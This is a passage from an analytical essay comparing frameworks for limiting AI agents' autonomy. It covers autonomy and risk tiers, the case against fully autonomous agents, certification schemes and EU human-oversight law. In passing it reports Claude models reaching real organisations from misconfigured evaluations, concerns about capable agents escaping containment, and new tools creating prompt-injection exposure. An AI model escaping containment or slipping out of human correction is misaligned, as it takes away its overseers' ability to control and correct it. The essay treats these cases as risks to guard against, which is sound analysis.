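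One of Zheng and colleagues' two cases is a system that repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. When a user tells it to "find and fix data gaps", a supervising agent has one sub-agent locate the gaps and another read the logs for the cause, then starts a "backfill" job to fill in the missing data. Zheng and colleagues rate each sub-agent C3 but the whole system C4, because together the parts plan and carry out a larger goal.

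The company could therefore have allowed A4, but it chose A3. An unsupervised backfill job can corrupt data that other systems depend on, so a person watches the results and approves the consequential steps. Zheng and colleagues also justify A3 by saying the repairs are reversible. That is only partly reassuring, because they warn that a bad job can silently lower data quality, and people can't reverse a fault until they notice it.

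The main difficulty is deciding which risks are acceptable, and the framework leaves that to the company's existing questionnaires. Another company could therefore apply the same framework to the same agent and reach a different level. The cap on autonomy is also debatable. Feng and colleagues' calculator agent runs all day unattended, which seems harmless, but its low capability would limit it to A1, where it could act only when called. The order of the lowest two levels is also odd, because an A1 agent may carry out a small task while an A2 agent may only advise. Moving an agent down from A2 to A1 could therefore give it more power to act.

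Zheng and colleagues say their two deployments demonstrate the framework's effectiveness, but they report no comparison with agents rated another way. The case for separate ratings therefore rests on the reasoning, which is good. Separate ratings require someone to decide whether a better model should get more freedom, which a single scale would seem to justify automatically.

### A tier set by the worst score

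Zheng and colleagues lower an agent's autonomy until the risk is acceptable. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, instead leave the agent unchanged and work out how strict its controls should be.

The assessor picks one of Feng and colleagues' five autonomy levels, then scores the agent from 1 (low risk) to 3 (high risk) on twelve dimensions. These include its authority to act, the number of people a mistake could affect, whether anyone can undo its actions, how sensitive its data is and how data could leave. The framework also has a checklist of what makes a system an agent and a list of extra risk factors, such as handling payments, but neither affects the final tier. The tier follows from these rules:

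- **High risk:** any dimension scores 3, or the agent is at Level 5.
- **Medium risk:** the highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5.
- **Low risk:** every dimension scores 1, and the average is below 1.5.

The average never changes the result, because it can't reach 1.5 unless at least one dimension scores 2 or 3, and such a score already makes the agent medium or high risk. Levels 3 and 4 can also raise the rating of an agent that is borderline between low and medium, though Liu and colleagues don't define "borderline". In practice, the worst single score nearly always determines the rating. They intended this, so that many low scores couldn't hide one serious danger.

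The testing consists of seven hypothetical profiles, one for each type of agent. Four were rated high risk, three medium and none low. Even a tool that only suggests code as a programmer types was rated medium, because it remembers the session and sees internal code. Elsewhere in the same paper, the expected rating for such tools is low.

The payments agent's score is harder to defend. In Liu and colleagues' scoring guide, full authority to execute transactions scores a 3, but they gave this agent a 1, the score for agents that only read or advise. It came out medium risk, while a decision-support tool came out high because it handles regulated data. Correcting that one score would put the payments agent in the high tier too, which suggests how much a rating can depend on scoring that Liu and colleagues acknowledge is subjective.

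Priya also can't use the tier to decide whether to let her agent send refunds. The agent's mistakes can reach the public, which scores a 3, so it is high risk whether it asks before every action or before none. She would learn from the tier that she needs continuous monitoring and perhaps an outside review, but she would need something more like Zheng and colleagues' process to choose the agent's level of autonomy.

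### Should any agent be fully autonomous?

Both frameworks leave room at the top for a fully autonomous agent, provided that the organisation can justify it and adds strict controls. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, would rule it out. Their argument has three premises:

1. The more control people give up to an agent, the greater the risks to people.
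2. An agent that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints could override human control.
3. Full autonomy has no clear benefit to set against these harms, and agents under partial human control offer a better balance.

To support the first premise, Mitchell and colleagues considered how greater agent autonomy affects 14 values, such as privacy, safety and accuracy. For example, an agent with access to more accounts can leak more, and an early error can spread through a longer chain of actions. They also found possible benefits that grow with autonomy, including efficiency and help for people with disabilities. Their argument relies on examples, not measurements, and it doesn't hold everywhere. In Anthropic's comparison of flagged coding sessions, serious harm was less common when a model reviewed the actions than when users did, though the users had chosen their own mode.

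Even if the first premise is true, it supports less autonomy at every level and doesn't specifically justify banning the highest. That justification has to come from the second premise, which depends on what "fully autonomous" means. In Mitchell and colleagues' table of agent levels, the top level covers any agent that creates and runs new code, which includes Priya's agent, Claude Code and Codex. Their main definition adds "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude a coding agent in a secure container. This narrower definition is more sensible, but under it an agent could become fully autonomous because of a hole in its container, without anyone deciding that it should.

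People who disagree about "full autonomy" may have different kinds of agent in mind. Feng and colleagues call an agent fully autonomous if its user can only watch it or switch it off. That would include an agent with three fixed tools and no way to receive instructions partway through a task, which Mitchell and colleagues wouldn't count as fully autonomous. Reavis reserves his highest level for agents that set their own goals.

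Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that full autonomy takes control away from the person or group directing the agent. They would accept it only if the agent's effects are contained, its alignment is robust and its capabilities are limited. Containment protects people outside the environment only while it holds, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that safety researchers worry about highly capable agents escaping. Limited capability makes an escape less likely, and alignment matters if one happens anyway. A test environment also may not be sealed at all, as when Claude models reached three real organisations from misconfigured evaluations.

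Feng and colleagues are more permissive. Their exception for closed environments doesn't also require limited capability, and their other exception covers work where a developer can show that human involvement makes the results worse.

In most published comparisons, agents that work with a person do better than fully autonomous ones. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies of three systems, Cocoa, CowPilot and Magentic-UI, that found this. Agents have improved since those studies, so this may change. But even if user involvement lowered the average quality of the work, that wouldn't be enough to justify Level 5. A user who makes five reports in a hundred slightly worse may also stop the one that would have published a customer list. A developer who wants to remove that user needs evidence about the worst outcomes as well as the average.

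Mitchell and colleagues report that supporters of full autonomy argue that building complete agents could help us understand human intelligence, and that strong AI systems could offset human error and irrationality. Some also expect artificial general intelligence to be fully autonomous, and its advocates hope it could help solve climate change and hunger and bring large economic gains. Most of these are arguments for capable agents rather than fully autonomous ones, since an agent could work on crop yields just as well if somebody could correct it.

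The argument about human error is different because it counts against human control itself. In a related argument for "more agency", Larry Maccherone calls for systems that can repair their own security gaps. An attack may spread too fast for anyone to approve each countermeasure. But this speed only supports letting the system act first, and its owner could still keep the power to correct it a minute later.

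Mitchell and colleagues answer with the example of a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared several warning systems and found the error. Priya has much less information to check against when her agent shows her one line of code.

Human control may also weaken with use. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI erodes the mental skills needed for good oversight. If they are right, an agent that Priya supervises closely today could become almost fully autonomous in practice without anyone changing a setting. They propose designing agents to support their overseers' judgment, and giving this the same priority as making the agents more capable.

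On balance, the case against agents that nobody can correct is persuasive outside sealed environments, because their advocates identify no benefit that requires giving up the ability to correct them. The case against agents that act for hours without asking is much weaker, because many useful agents already do so and their owners can still step in.

### Who could set the limit

Five parties could decide how much autonomy an agent gets, and each is well placed to judge something different.

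| Who decides | What they can judge best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| User | What they want from this task | May switch off checks to save time |
| Developer | What the agent and its safeguards can do | Sells the agent and can't foresee every use |
| Deploying organisation | What a mistake would cost it, and who could respond | May care less about harm to outsiders |
| Outside certifier | Whether the developer's claims hold up | Tests one version, away from its daily work |
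| Legislator | What outsiders should not have to accept | Acts slowly and writes for broad classes of system |

The developer, the shop and Priya can share the decision. The developer could set a maximum, the shop could lower it for refunds, and Priya could lower it again on a day when she has reason to be careful. This works only if nobody can raise a limit set by someone above them. Zheng and colleagues give the main decision to the deploying organisation, which should allow no more autonomy than it is prepared to take responsibility for. This is a good rule for damage to the organisation's own data, but it protects outsiders less well, because an organisation may readily accept responsibility for harming them if it never expects to be held liable.

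*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) divides responsibility for overseeing agents between developers and deployers. Developers should build ways for agents to pause and request human input, and use performance data to decide when to relax approval requirements. Deployers should choose the kinds of oversight that suit their work and match them to the risk, reversibility and complexity of each action. When agents delegate to one another across organisations, whoever runs the software that coordinates them should oversee the whole chain. The document is a statement of research priorities, separate from the Singapore government's framework for agentic AI.

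Under this principle, greater autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". Refunds suit this approach well. If Priya's agent prepares 1,000 refunds without a mistake, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%, but at 500 refunds a month, that would be one or two wrong payments of about $40 each. She could accept that and let the agent issue refunds without her approval.

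Priya could learn little from the agent's refund record about whether it should delete old customer accounts. It might do that only twice a year, so it would need centuries to build up a comparable record, and one mistake could be permanent. The refund record also applies to a particular model with particular tools. If the supplier replaces the model, Priya has to decide how much of the old evidence still counts.

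### Certificates and changing tools

Feng and colleagues would add an outside certifier to issue "autonomy certificates". Each certificate is a digital document that states the highest autonomy level at which an agent may operate with a given model, prompts and tools in a given environment.

To get a certificate, the developer gives the certifier a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. The idea comes from safety cases, in which a company argues from evidence that a system is safe for a stated use. The certifier, which could be a government institute, a non-profit or a company, also runs its own private tests. If the agent passes, the certificate goes into its metadata, where other developers and their agents can read it.

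A new tool voids the certificate because it can change when the agent ought to involve its user. For example, an agent that gains a tool for altering a database may need approval in situations that didn't exist during the tests. Moving the agent to a new environment also voids the certificate. In either case, the developer has to apply again, although Feng and colleagues suggest a faster route for minor updates.

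Suppose the supplier of Priya's agent adds or changes a tool every Monday. If each update needs a four-week full review, the supplier must either release uncertified versions or cut its updates from 52 a year to about 13. If the faster route for minor changes takes two days, Priya gets those updates on Wednesday. The scheme therefore works only if most changes count as minor.

It's hard to tell which changes to an agent's tools add danger. A tool that reads courier websites can add danger even though it looks minor and changes nothing. If the agent already sees customer records and sends replies, the new tool completes the "lethal trifecta" by bringing in text from strangers. A reviewer who examined only the new tool would miss this. A refund tool looks like a major change but adds little danger if the payment system holds every refund until Priya approves it.

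It would be better to certify the boundary around such an agent's tools. The certifier could test the software that holds refunds and live updates for approval, and confirm that the agent has no other route to the shop. The supplier could then change tools every week inside that boundary and need a new review only to widen it. This would suit limits that software enforces, but it would work less well for a Level 3 agent. Such an agent is supposed to consult its user at sensible moments, which depends on the model's behaviour, and a new tool could alter that behaviour.

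Tools can also change without the supplier's knowledge. An outside company might add a delete function to a tool without changing its name. The certificate would have to record each tool's exact version, and software would have to compare those versions with the agent's current tools before each session.

Even an up-to-date certificate could omit the information Priya needs most, namely which actions require approval. It would have shown Level 4 both before and after she let her agent update the live shop without approval, so it should list those actions as well as the level. Feng and colleagues present certificates as an early proposal and report no trial of them.

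### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act doesn't use autonomy levels, and its rule on human oversight doesn't set a maximum level of autonomy. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the rule as it stood on 27 July 2026. The rule applies to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that depends largely on what people use a system for. It would probably cover an agent that screens job applicants, but probably not Priya's coding agent.

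Suppose a company uses such a screening agent. Its provider has to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. The provider can build the safeguards in, specify safeguards for the employer to put in place, or do both, and they must match the risks, the level of autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the recruiter who oversees the agent must be able to:

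- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it, so that it halts in a safe state.

These requirements mostly cover what the recruiter must be able to do. Article 14 doesn't generally require anyone to approve each action, so the agent could rank applicants overnight. It would be harder to defend an agent that also sent the rejections and gave the recruiter only an off-switch, because applicants would receive the decisions before she could override them.

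Remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, has a stricter rule. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026, giving companies more time to comply. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to systems inside products that already have EU safety rules. The stand-alone rules were originally due on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review warns companies not to mistake the delay for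 a broad pause in regulation.

Rules that depend on how a system is used are hard to apply to a general-purpose agent. An office assistant might draft letters on Monday and, at a manager's request, rank job applicants on Tuesday. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that general-purpose agents can carry risks from one sector to another and behave unexpectedly in settings that nobody planned for. Article 14 covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but only for systems that already count as high-risk. The provider could make its legal position clearer by blocking the assistant from hiring decisions or by building it to meet the high-risk rules from the start.

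Official guidance in the United States leaves more to the organisation. Zheng and colleagues' company built its process on the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Liu and colleagues list this framework among influential but largely voluntary guidance. They also report that US banking regulators explicitly excluded generative and agentic AI when they revised their guidance on financial models in 2026. A bank that wants an agent to approve loans will therefore find no limit on the agent's autonomy in that guidance, and has to set one itself.
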